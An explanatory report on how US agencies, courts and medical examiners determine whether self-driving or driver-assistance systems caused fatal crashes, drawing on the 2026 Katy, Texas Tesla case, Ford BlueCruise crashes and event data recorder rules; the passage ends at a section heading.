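# How investigators decide whether an autonomous machine caused a death

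## Who investigates such a death, and what does each investigator mean by "cause"?

In the United States, several bodies may investigate what part a self-driving car, a driver-assistance system or an industrial robot played in a fatal accident. They can include a federal safety board, one or two regulators, a medical examiner, the police, a prosecutor and a civil court, and they do not all mean the same thing by "cause". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates aviation, rail, road, marine and pipeline accidents, publishes the fullest accounts.

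Most of these bodies began investigating a crash in Katy, Texas, near Houston, within a month. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a Tesla Model 3 was traveling along a residential street on the evening of June 19, 2026. It went straight through the junction at the end of the street, where through traffic has to turn right, then crossed part of a driveway and crashed into a house, fatally injuring 76-year-old Martha Avila, who was inside. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's driver-assistance software. Investigators found in the car's data that he then overrode the software by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed.

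### The questions each body asks

The NTSB tries to find out what would prevent the next such crash. According to Airways, it cannot order a regulator or a manufacturer to adopt its recommendations, and it leaves crimes to the police or the FBI.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does have such power. It sets vehicle safety standards and can order recalls, so it investigates whether a model has a defect that exposes people to an unreasonable risk. One crash is evidence of such a defect but seldom settles the question. At Katy the agency opened a special crash investigation, a detailed study of a single event. It typically opens more than 100 of these a year, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026), and earlier ones helped it write its airbag rules. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*,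 counted 46 in the past decade that concerned Tesla's self-driving or driver-assistance technology.

NHTSA also investigates whole fleets. It is investigating 3.2 million Teslas to determine whether Full Self-Driving fails to warn drivers in fog and other poor visibility. The Katy crash happened on a dry road in clear daylight, so NHTSA could find that defect and order a recall without learning anything about why Avila died. It can also find a defect when no one has died. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) told manufacturers that a software defect exists once the engineering cause of the hazard is known.

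Avila was at home, so the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, had no role in the Katy investigation. It investigates when, for example, a robot arm kills an employee. Its inspectors ask whether the employer broke a safety standard or breached the general duty to keep the workplace free of recognized hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. They can cite an employer for an unguarded machine even if a guard would not have saved the worker. Cause matters more in a criminal case under the workplace safety statute, where prosecutors must show that a willful violation caused the employee's death.

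A medical examiner or coroner records the underlying cause on the death certificate, meaning the injury or disease that began the chain of events leading to death. The examiner also records a manner of death: natural, accident, suicide, homicide or undetermined. "Blunt force injuries, accident" could describe a death from a brake failure, a software error or a driver's mistake. "Homicide" here means only that another person's act killed someone. The NTSB uses this work, and under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) it may obtain a local autopsy report or order an autopsy itself.

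Police and prosecutors ask whether anyone committed a crime. Harris County authorities arrested the Katy driver on July 1 on a charge of manslaughter, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash* (2026). In Texas, manslaughter means recklessly causing another person's death, so the prosecutor has to prove both that the driver caused the death and that the driver was reckless. A driver who kills someone through a momentary slip has caused the death but may not be guilty of manslaughter.

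A civil court decides who must pay. Covering Katy News reported that Avila's family sued the driver and Tesla four days after the crash, asking for more than $1 million. They accuse the driver of negligence and allege that Tesla's software did not adequately detect hazards or monitor the driver and came with inadequate warnings. They also allege that the car either failed to recognize the end of the street or accelerated without a command. Tesla said publicly, before filing anything in court, that the driver had kept the pedal to the floor even after the car hit the house.

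These inquiries overlap. The family's suit and the manslaughter charge came before the NTSB published its preliminary report on July 15. The agency's final report, with its finding on cause, was due 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened, according to Bloomberg News' *NTSB Opens Probe Into Fatal Tesla Crash in Texas*. A jury could well decide what caused Avila's death before the NTSB does.

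### Probable cause and contributing factors

Congress requires the NTSB to establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of the accidents it investigates (NTSB, 2017). A probable cause is the Board's formal statement of what brought an accident about, and an accident may have more than one. The term is unrelated to the probable cause a police officer needs for an arrest. Below probable cause, the Board can name contributing factors, which are conditions that helped bring the accident about. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), on a death in Tempe, Arizona, gives the probable cause as a distracted operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. The contributing factors included poor safety management at Uber, which was testing the car.

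The Board's practice suggests that the first item on such a list is not necessarily the culprit, though readers naturally take it that way. In the guidance attached to its *Certification of Party Representative*, the form that outside participants sign, the NTSB calls safety recommendations its most important product and notes that they may address deficiencies with no direct bearing on the probable cause. After Tempe it addressed every recommendation to a government body, an association of state officials or Uber, though the probable cause was the conduct of one person in the driver's seat. *Safety in the Skies*, a review of the NTSB's aviation work by the research organization RAND, proposed that the agency go further, including with a "more expansive statement of causation".

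Under section 831.4 of the regulations, NTSB investigations are "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties", and the agency does not conduct them to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Other agencies may run their own inquiries and share what they find, but they may not take part in determining the probable cause. Courts cannot review the result. When the NTSB identified a pilot, Georgina Joshi, as the most likely cause of a 2006 plane crash, her father gathered new evidence and asked the agency to reconsider. It refused, and the D.C. Circuit (2015), a federal appeals court, dismissed his case because the NTSB's reports are not final orders that a court can review. The court said that damage to a person's reputation did not change this, since the finding has no legal consequences and Congress has barred the use of NTSB reports in civil suits for damages.

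### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees, and a company's engineers usually understand its software better than anyone else, so the agency brings in outside experts. Under its party system, the investigator in charge may invite organizations to join the fact-finding if their products, staff or activities were involved in the accident and they can supply qualified technical people. In the Katy investigation, the parties were Tesla and the Harris County Sheriff's Office.

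Party representatives may not withhold relevant information from the NTSB, and they may not comment publicly on the cause until the Board adopts its final report. Lawyers, insurers and people who represent claimants may not serve as representatives. The representatives join working groups, each under an NTSB chairman, and sign the group's field notes, writing in any objection they cannot resolve. The chairman then drafts a factual report for them to check. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties have no role in the analysis or in writing the final report, though each may submit its own proposed findings of cause, which go into the public docket.

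This arrangement is practical because the manufacturer can decode its own records and, if it learns of a fault during the inquiry, start on a remedy at once. But it can also create conflicts of interest. At Katy, Tesla was helping to establish facts on which a family was suing it, while nobody representing that family could serve on the investigation. The sheriff's office was both a party and the agency handling the criminal case. To guard against self-interested parties, the NTSB can subpoena evidence and keeps the analysis to its own staff. Neither safeguard helps much if investigators do not know that a particular record exists.

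The party system broke down publicly in 2018, after a Tesla Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, that March, killing Walter Huang. Tesla, a party to the investigation, released crash data on its own. The NTSB's chairman telephoned Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who said that the company wished to remain a party. Days later Tesla issued another statement, which NTSB (2018), in its letter ending the company's party status, described as incomplete, analytical and speculative about the cause. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, reported that Tesla presented the break as its own withdrawal, made to forestall the removal. Musk had already argued on Twitter, in a post that Fortune (2018) reproduced, that "NHTSA regulates cars, not NTSB, which is an advisory body", and that holding back critical crash data would be unsafe.

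Musk was right about the division of powers, but a company that loses party status is still subject to the investigation. In a statement reprinted by AutoConnectedCar (2018), the NTSB said that it still expected Tesla to cooperate with requests for data. The company loses its place among the people assembling the facts, but is free to give the public its own version first. At Katy, Tesla executives published the pedal and speed figures within four days. The NTSB's preliminary report later confirmed the figures, but they were a selection. They are evidence of who commanded the speed, but they don't explain why a driver would floor the accelerator toward a house.

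### What the machine was supposed to do

Investigators need to know what a machine was supposed to do before they can decide whether it failed. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. A Level 2 system (partial automation) steers, accelerates and brakes continuously, but the human driver remains fully responsible for driving. Systems at Level 3 and above are called automated driving systems (ADS) and are designed to do the whole driving task, at least on certain roads or in certain conditions. At Level 3, a person must still take over when the system alerts them to. A Level 4 system needs no human backup within its set conditions, and a Level 5 system would not be limited to set conditions.

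Tesla classes Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as Level 2. Condon notes that the company added "Supervised" after regulators and experts complained that the original name misled drivers, who had to keep their eyes on the road. A level describes a system's design and assigns a duty. The Level 2 label therefore means that the Katy driver had a duty to watch the road, but it doesn't show whether the software contributed to the crash.

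### The but-for test, and cause as against fault

Most of these investigators share one basic idea of cause, which lawyers call the but-for test: X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. On the published data, the driver's use of the accelerator easily meets this test. Had he not pressed it, the car would very probably not have reached 70 mph on that street, and Avila would very probably have lived. But the street layout, which pointed the car at a house, and Avila's presence in the front room also meet it. Each body selects the causes that suit its purpose, so a road engineer might focus on the layout, while a prosecutor has to focus on a person or company that can be charged. Texas criminal law starts from the same test, but excuses a defendant whose conduct was clearly insufficient to produce the result when some other cause was clearly sufficient.

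The test's answer also depends on which event is Y. Investigators of road deaths often ask what caused the crash, which is a separate question from who or what caused the death. In November 2024 a Tesla Cybertruck hit a tree in Piedmont, California, and caught fire, and three of the four people in it died. The parents of one of them, 19-year-old Krysta Tsukahara, claim in a lawsuit described by Fortune (2025) that she survived the impact with minor injuries and died of smoke inhalation and burns because she was trapped inside. If they are right, whatever sent the truck into the tree caused the crash, and whatever kept her from getting out was also a cause of her death. An inquiry that stopped at the cause of the crash would miss the second cause, and investigators can tell the two apart by using the medical examiner's finding on burns and smoke.

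Cause also differs from fault, which requires that someone fell short of a standard of conduct. A careful driver who hits a child darting out from behind a parked van has caused the injury without being at fault. If another car rams an unlicensed driver at a red light, the unlicensed driver is at fault for being on the road, but the missing license did not cause the collision. This distinction is why the NTSB can name causes without assigning blame.

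Cause and fault are harder to separate in practice than in the regulations. Probable-cause statements often name something a person did not do, such as watching the road. In the Tempe crash, the Board named the Uber car's operator, rather than anyone else who did not brake, because watching the road was her job. That choice relies on a view of who ought to have acted. Counting an omission as a cause therefore involves part of the idea of fault, even when investigators punish no one.

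Two agencies can reach different conclusions after the same crash without either being wrong. In an invented case, a Level 2 car runs into an unlit trailer at night and the driver dies. The driver had been looking at a phone for nine seconds, and the manufacturer had set the car to warn inattentive drivers after ten. Tests show that a warning at five seconds would have left time to steer around the trailer. The NTSB names the driver's inattention as the probable cause and the ten-second setting as a contributing factor, and recommends a shorter one. NHTSA finds from the records of 300,000 cars of the same model that they crash no more often than comparable cars, and closes its inquiry without finding a defect. The NTSB has concluded that the setting contributed to this death, and NHTSA that it does not make the model unreasonably dangerous. These conclusions would contradict each other only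 if the agencies disagreed about a fact, for instance if NHTSA's engineers concluded that a driver so absorbed in a phone would have ignored the earlier warning too.

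## What does the machine record, and how far can the record be trusted?

Investigators get much of their information about a car's last seconds from the car itself. In the invented case of the unlit trailer, they could tell that the driver had looked at a phone for nine seconds, but many cars would not have kept a long enough record to show this. The module that tracks the driver's eyes in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E saves only the last five seconds before a crash.

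Nearly every new car has an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed and pedal data. A car with driver assistance may also log what its software detected and did, store camera images and send data to the manufacturer. Phone companies and streaming services also keep records.

### The event data recorder

An event data recorder (EDR) is usually part of the module that fires the airbags. It keeps the latest readings in temporary memory, overwriting them continually until a crash triggers it to copy them to permanent memory. A capacitor supplies the power because the crash may cut off the battery. Federal rules (49 CFR Part 563) do not require carmakers to install an EDR, but they specify what an installed one must record. NHTSA estimated in *Event Data Recorders* (2024) that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles had one.

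The rules require every EDR to record 15 items. Three of them describe the approach to the crash: the car's speed, the position of the accelerator or throttle, and whether the brake was on. Manufacturers may add engine speed, steering, anti-lock braking and stability control, in a standard format. They must make a download tool commercially available, so police can usually read an EDR without the manufacturer's help.

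A "brake on" entry can come from a foot resting on the pedal or a tap to switch off cruise control. The rules let an EDR record either accelerator or throttle position, which don't always match in a car with an electronic throttle. The difference matters in a case like Katy, where the family alleges that the car may have accelerated without a command. A pedal reading is evidence of what the driver's foot did, whereas a throttle reading could also reflect an instruction from the software. Neither shows what the driver meant to do. The rules also don't require an EDR to record whether a driver-assistance system was on.

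Under the original rules, an event data recorder (EDR) takes two readings a second for the five seconds before a crash, or 11 readings of each item. Five seconds is often too short. Researchers at Virginia Tech studied crash records for NHTSA and found that the driver had begun to steer before the recording started in 88% of road departures, 80% of rear-end collisions and 64% of crashes at intersections. They estimated that 20 seconds would capture the driver's actions in 90% of cases. Two readings a second can also miss brief actions, such as a driver flooring the accelerator for a quarter of a second.

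In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a standard requiring event data recorders (EDRs) to store the 20 seconds before a crash at ten readings a second, or 201 readings of each item. After carmakers petitioned, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) postponed the start of compliance from September 1, 2027 to September 1, 2028. From that date 25% of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles must comply, and the share rises each year until it reaches 100% on September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

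The carmakers argued that some EDRs would need more memory and larger capacitors, and would be costly to redesign in the middle of a model's life. Their trade association added that some companies might have to switch EDRs off, which the rules allow, until they could redesign them. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the change needed little more than new software and a small amount of memory. NHTSA estimated that the change would cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per vehicle. That makes the campaigners' case on cost look fairly strong, though the agency also had to weigh the risk of losing records altogether.

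An EDR can also fail to record a fatal crash. It saves a record when an airbag fires or when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. A car that hits a pedestrian may not slow that sharply. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording. NHTSA left the idea for a possible future rule.

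### What two Ford crashes left behind

Other recorders may show whether driver assistance was on, and the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes them in unusual detail. The report covers two nighttime crashes involving Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. On February 24, 2024, in San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E hit a stationary Honda and killed its driver. On March 3, in Philadelphia, another hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota, killing the drivers of both. The NTSB attributed the crashes mainly to the Ford drivers' inattention to the road. Each Mach-E had three modules that could save crash data and belonged to two of Ford's programs for collecting data wirelessly.

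| Recorder | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag module (includes the EDR) | 5 seconds; 74.7 mph at impact, no braking | 5 seconds; 72.4 mph at impact, no braking |
| Driver-monitoring module | 5 seconds of eye direction, one photograph | 5 seconds of eye direction, one photograph |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing | 2 seconds before impact, six images around it |
| "Telematic One": continuous data from mapped highways | 10 minutes, ending 5½ minutes before the crash | Nothing from that trip |
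| "Telematic Two": changes in driver monitoring | Two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash | One alert, 26 seconds before the crash |

The driver-monitoring module stores both measurements and the software's assessment of them, and the assessment alone can be misleading. In the San Antonio crash, the measurements show that the driver looked at the road for one of the last five seconds, in three glances of no more than 0.4 seconds each, and at the center screen the rest of the time. The same file classifies him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford's software restarted its distraction timer whenever he glanced at the road for 0.2 seconds, so he never reached the five-second limit during that period.

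The measurements in Philadelphia were misleading too. The module recorded the driver's eyes as on the windshield for all five seconds, but its one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows her left hand around a dark object near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators seated another person in the same position in a matching car and asked him to look at a phone held there. Each time, the system recorded his eyes as on the windshield. The record therefore can't show that the driver wasn't looking at a phone, though the test doesn't prove that she was.

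The BlueCruise module holds the closest thing these cars have to a full system log, a record of what an automated system sensed, predicted, decided and did. In Philadelphia it recorded a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead two seconds before impact. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact it recorded no vehicle, and at 0.4 seconds it recorded a stationary one 49 feet away. Its confidence in these detections stayed at zero on a scale of zero to five, and automatic emergency braking required a five. The forward camera's image from one second before impact shows the stopped Hyundai about 100 feet ahead. An investigator needs the image as well as the log to establish that the system missed the car, because the log shows what the software detected, which may differ from what was on the road.

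Even this log left important questions open. It contains a request for a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, but not whether the warning sounded. Investigators could not establish from two seconds of data whether a car that swerved away had hidden the Hyundai until the last moment, which affects whether an attentive driver could have stopped. The images measured only 120 by 160 pixels. No module recorded the speed limit the car had detected, or whether the feature that adjusts its speed to the limit was on. That was a serious omission because the crash happened at 27 mph over the limit.

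In San Antonio the BlueCruise module saved nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had stopped it from saving data. Police footage shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterward, so the car had power by then, but it may have lost power briefly at impact. The NTSB could not determine why the data was missing. Nobody knows whether the Ford's sensors detected the Honda or whether the collision warning sounded, because no other module recorded those things.

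Developers of automated driving systems generally keep far more data than the event data recorder (EDR) rules require. In the Tempe crash, investigators used Uber's log to follow how the software's classification of the pedestrian changed over several seconds. The EDR rules do not cover factory robots.

### Phones and streaming services

Phone records can show that a driver was using a phone, but ordinary carrier records cover calls and texts and include little about app use. The Philadelphia driver's records showed a five-second outgoing call nine minutes before the crash and nothing later. The NTSB still judged that she had probably been using the phone, largely because of the photograph and the evidence that she was looking ahead without reacting. Investigators never obtained the phone, and the state police could not download its contents.

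The San Antonio driver had made no calls and sent no texts on one phone in the three hours before the crash. Police footage showed he had a second phone, with an internet-based number that belonged to Google. According to the NTSB, Google had supplied no data by the time of the report, despite several subpoena requests. A lack of calls and texts on one phone is therefore weak evidence that a driver was not using any phone.

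App and streaming logs can supply some of what the machine doesn't record. In Tempe, police got viewing records from the streaming service Hulu. Such a log can show that a phone was playing a program at the moment of impact, but not whether the driver was watching, so investigators compare it with footage of the driver's face or eye-tracking data, if either exists.

### A recorder for who was driving

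Regulators outside the United States have specified a recorder that covers what the EDR rules leave out. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, requires a data storage system for automated driving. The device records the date and time whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts an emergency maneuver, and whenever the driver overrides it. Each entry must also allow investigators to identify the software version.

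An EDR could show that a car began to brake 1.5 seconds before impact, while the UN device could show that the system was driving and had already asked the human to take over. Neither would show what the system had detected. The UN device's clock need only be accurate to within a second, during which a car at 72 mph travels 106 feet, so investigators may not be able to match its entries exactly to the EDR's readings.

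The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). These rules, too, require a data storage system, UN News (2026) reported. Before the vote, the UN's working group on recorders had agreed to require images covering the seven seconds before and the seven seconds after a triggering event, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) lists fire-resistant storage among the questions the group had not resolved in February.

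A group within the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) asked NHTSA to adopt the group's standard for such recorders. NHTSA declined because the request went beyond a rule about recording time. The agency is taking part in the UN's work on a global technical regulation. If the United States votes for one, NHTSA will have to begin a rulemaking to consider it.

Even that would not cover BlueCruise or Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which are Level 2 systems. The European Union requires event data recorders in new cars to record the state of accident-avoidance systems, including automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering. These rules don't name partial automation, but the NTSB considers that they cover it in effect.

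### Crashes the manufacturer does not hear about

NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes since 2021, under Standing General Order 2021-01. A company must report a crash if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and it killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report a crash after learning of it, so they don't have to report crashes they never learn of.

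Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks after it happened, when its staff read a post by the driver on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called because a state police officer had asked the agency about BlueCruise. Neither telematics program in the table transmitted direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, because Ford had built them to evaluate BlueCruise. The cars also had a separate emergency-call feature, which is off by default. In Philadelphia it was on, and it sent Ford data about the crash but not about whether BlueCruise was active. Ford therefore collected data about crashes and about BlueCruise but had no way to connect them.

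The national figures suggest that this happens often. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker had reported more than 99. Ford had submitted 35 reports, and nine companies had each submitted fewer than ten. Level 2 systems are common in other carmakers' cars too. In a study of nine carmakers, not including Tesla, 54% of 2023 models could keep themselves centered in a lane. The main difference seems to be that Tesla's cars report their own crashes. Tesla listed telematics as the source for 83% of its reports, while Ford listed it for only two of its 35, one of which involved a test vehicle.

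The NTSB concluded that the database probably doesn't show the full extent of Level 2 crashes. Differences in how well the systems perform may explain some of the gap between manufacturers, but Tesla's 85% does not measure relative danger. Investigators of a single death may also search the database for earlier crashes of the same kind and find none because the manufacturer never heard of them.

### What the NTSB wants cars to record

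In letters of April 14, 2026, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA for two changes. New cars with Level 2 systems should automatically notify the manufacturer of any crash that it has to report. Their EDRs should also record, at a minimum:

- whether the system was available;
- whether it was engaged, and whether it refused an attempt to switch it on;
- what alerts it gave the driver;
- faults in AEB, forward collision warning, driver monitoring, lane-departure prevention, lane centering and the partial automation itself, and in any other system deemed necessary.

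This list would show whether a system was on, and police could probably find that out with an ordinary download tool. It would also show whether the driver had received a warning. But it does not include the objects the sensors detected, so it would not necessarily have filled the worst gap in San Antonio.

The NTSB first made a similar request in 2017, after a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. It asked the Department of Transportation to define the necessary data and NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles. By 2020 the NTSB had classified the response as unacceptable. In 2024 NHTSA's agenda included a first step toward a rule on Level 2 data, but the agency dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB then closed its 2017 recommendations, again as "unacceptable action", and replaced them with the new ones.

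NHTSA's next rule on EDRs, issued five weeks after the letters, postponed the longer recording time and added no Level 2 data. The agency explained that Congress had told it to set the recording period. In 2024 it also said that it might consider further data in a later rule, and that manufacturers could record driver-assistance data voluntarily. Ford did, but its most detailed module failed in one of the two Ford crashes and kept two seconds of data in the other.

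### How investigators check a record

Investigators compare sources of evidence that could not all be wrong in the same way. In Philadelphia the airbag module recorded a speed of 72.4 mph at impact and the BlueCruise module recorded 72.3 mph. This agreement is only limited reassurance, because modules in the same car may take their speed from the same sensors. Evidence from outside the car helps more. The absence of tire marks from braking before the impact fits the electronic record that nobody braked. The Hyundai's recorder showed that it was stationary with its engine idling. In San Antonio the Honda was too old for investigators to download any data, so they examined its light bulbs and found a stretched filament, which showed that a brake or parking light had been on.

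Sources can also agree on a wrong figure. The Philadelphia driver told police that she had been going no more than 64 mph, and according to Ford, the car's automatic emergency call would also have reported a frontal crash at 64 mph. An investigator with only those two sources might have accepted the figure. But the BlueCruise module recorded that the car had already slowed to 68.5 mph 0.2 seconds after the crash. The emergency system probably took its reading just after the impact, while the car was slowing.

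Clocks cause a similar problem. The police report put the Philadelphia crash at 3:20 a.m., but the car's data put it at 3:16, and the NTSB adopted that time. So the driver's last call, at 3:07, was nine minutes before the crash instead of thirteen. The difference hardly matters for a call, but a four-minute error could make a text message sent before the crash appear to have been sent after it, or the reverse.

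Investigators build a single timeline by finding an event that appears in more than one record. The NTSB treated the moment the modules were triggered as the moment of impact, and matched Ford's telematic data to the time stamp in the driver-monitoring module. The telematic data begin 15 minutes and 52 seconds before the crash, which agrees with the airbag module's record, which places the crash in the 16th minute after the driver switched the car on.

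The readings within one EDR are also not synchronized. At two readings a second, a speed and a brake entry in the same row may be nearly half a second apart, and a car doing 72 mph travels about 53 feet in half a second. At ten readings a second, the uncertainty in the car's position falls to about 11 feet.

The chain of custody lists everyone who has held a piece of evidence and what each of them did with it. Downloading data from a car's event data recorder (EDR) leaves the original intact, and the recorder locks its record after an airbag deployment. After a less severe crash, a later event may overwrite the record, so investigators try to secure the car early. For digital files, they also normally compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. In San Antonio, the police removed and read the airbag module, while the NTSB removed the other two modules and Ford decrypted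 their data. A hash made after decryption would prove only that the file had not changed since Ford produced it. Investigators can partly address this limitation by copying the encrypted memory first and supervising the decryption. Telematic data are harder to secure because the original is on the manufacturer's servers.

Investigators also have to establish which software version the car was running, since an update can change how it behaves. Both Fords were running BlueCruise 1.0, which Ford said was the factory-installed version. Tests on a matching car need that version, or they may show how a different system behaves. Map data can matter as much. The Philadelphia car had the latest map available, but the map listed the speed limit as 55 mph when signs in the work zone showed 45.

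### Who holds the evidence

The police in both cities could read the EDR but not the BlueCruise data. Ford needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver-monitoring system to extract that module's record. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. The drivers said it was on, but drivers may be mistaken, and some have a reason to blame the car. Relying on the manufacturer gives a company that faces a lawsuit control over the first reading of the evidence, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a missing record never existed or was not produced. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a suit over a 2019 death in Florida, the plaintiffs' side recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find.

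Manufacturers have privacy and security reasons for restricting access to the data. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in an EDR belong to the vehicle's owner or lessee, and others may retrieve them only under listed exceptions, such as anonymized safety research. For telematic data, manufacturers rely instead on the owner's consent. Ford requires it before a driver first uses BlueCruise, though owners can withdraw it later. In its comments to NHTSA, the IEEE group warned that strangers with access to a car's diagnostic port could copy or delete crash data. It proposed encrypting the data with a key that the owner and legally authorized investigators could use, which suggests that the data can be protected even if the manufacturer isn't the only one able to read them.

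The third reason is commercial, and it explains most redaction. Companies that report crashes under the Standing General Order may ask NHTSA to withhold confidential business information from the public version. Tesla has used this to withhold software versions and its descriptions of the crashes. When *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the missing details, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to work out how well each combination of its hardware and software performed.

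The argument has some force, because crash records sorted by software version would be useful to a rival, but they would be useful to safety researchers for the same reason. Without the version, researchers can't tell whether an update made a type of crash more or less common, and without the description they may not know which vehicle hit which. Redaction affects the NTSB less, since it can subpoena the full record for a crash it investigates. But it investigates few crashes, and for most of the rest the public has only the redacted report.

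## Was the machine in control when the harm happened?

Drivers, police and manufacturers often disagree about whether automation was driving when a crash happened, and the first account is often wrong. According to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes from 2018 to August 2023 in which someone had alleged that Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system, was in use. The agency found that 81 were unrelated to Autopilot or happened without the full system on, and it set aside another 131 as indeterminate.

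### Four possible states

In the seconds before a crash, a driver-assistance system may be engaged with no contrary input from the driver. It may be engaged but partly overridden by a driver input, such as a press on the accelerator. It may have disengaged moments before impact, either on its own or because the driver canceled it. Or the driver may never have engaged it.

| State | Evidence that usually identifies it | Examples |
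|---|---|---|
| Engaged | Log or telematic data show the system on, with no driver input | San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024 |
| Engaged but overridden | The system is on, and pedal or steering data show a driver input | Katy, 2026; Saratoga, 2020 |
| Disengaged moments before impact | The log gives the time it switched off and, ideally, the reason | Tesla crashes at emergency scenes, 2018–2022 |
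| Never engaged | The log shows no activation, and tests show that the system could not have run on that road or at that speed | Spring, 2021 |

These states can differ between functions in the same car. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (Marquette Law School Faculty Blog, 2026) reports evidence at the *Benavides* trial that pressing the accelerator overrides the cruise control but leaves Autosteer, automatic emergency braking and collision warnings on.

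Turning the steering wheel hard enough switches off a Tesla's Autosteer but leaves the cruise control running, so the car holds its speed while the driver may believe that it is still steering. In an analysis of 446 Tesla crashes, NHTSA found 55 in which the driver seemed to have done this without realizing it. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override.

The driver had taken over the steering in all 55 cases, but an investigator who stopped there would miss how it happened. The other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused their lane centering while the driver steered and then resumed it. Tesla's design made it easier for drivers to take over by accident, and NHTSA named that design, together with driver inattention, as the key contributor to these crashes.

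### Katy: engaged but overridden

The Katy driver told police that the car had been driving itself. He said he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). Sheriff's investigators gave a different account in the arrest affidavit, which KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy-area home* (2026) summarizes. With the driver's consent, they had downloaded data from the airbag module, camera footage, and records of steering, braking, acceleration and speed.

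On their account, he finished what seemed to be his last delivery at about 8:02 p.m., a minute before the crash, and looked alert as he walked back to the car. The car later slowed almost to a stop, and he pressed the accelerator to keep it moving. As it approached a left turn moments later, the software switched on the turn signal. He pressed the accelerator again, steadily harder, until the pedal reached 100%. The car did not make the turn. It reached 73 mph, hit a curb and left the ground, and he had not braked in the last minute.

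News reports differ about the seconds before a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) reported that the accelerator was all the way down within six seconds, while Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* reported that the driver held it all the way down for about six seconds. The difference matters because a driver who has pressed the wrong pedal has more chance to notice the mistake if the pedal stays down that long.

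The NTSB's preliminary report also treated the software as engaged but overridden. It did not determine a probable cause, and the agency warned that the information in it could change. The headline on Condon's article claimed that a human was "actually" steering the car, but the report established only that the man had pressed the accelerator.

It is still unclear whether the driver or the software was steering. Electrek argued that Full Self-Driving keeps steering and navigating when a driver presses the accelerator. A Marquette Law School Faculty Blog post called the word "overridden" probably at least somewhat misleading, though its author was not certain how the software responds. ABC7 Chicago reported that the steering wheel turned right, but did not make clear whether the driver or the software turned it. If the software was still steering, the NTSB will need to explain why the car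 went straight on where the road ended. The preliminary report also leaves open whether the car gave a collision warning or tried to brake.

The pedal data fit several explanations. The driver may have been speeding on purpose, pressed the wrong pedal while trying to brake, or lost consciousness with his foot on the accelerator. Investigators found searches on his phone from weeks earlier, such as "Tesla FSD too timid". These fit a driver who nudges the car through a stop sign, but they are weaker evidence that he would deliberately drive at a house. Electrek thinks he more likely panicked and pressed the wrong pedal, and argues that hesitant software teaches drivers to keep a foot ready on the accelerator. That is plausible, though the evidence for it in this case is the same searches and his earlier press of the accelerator.

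These explanations matter most in the criminal case, because a slip of the foot may not be reckless enough for manslaughter. In mid-July, Covering Katy reported that the driver was still in jail, with bond set at $150,000, and that his next court date was August 10.

### Spring and Saratoga

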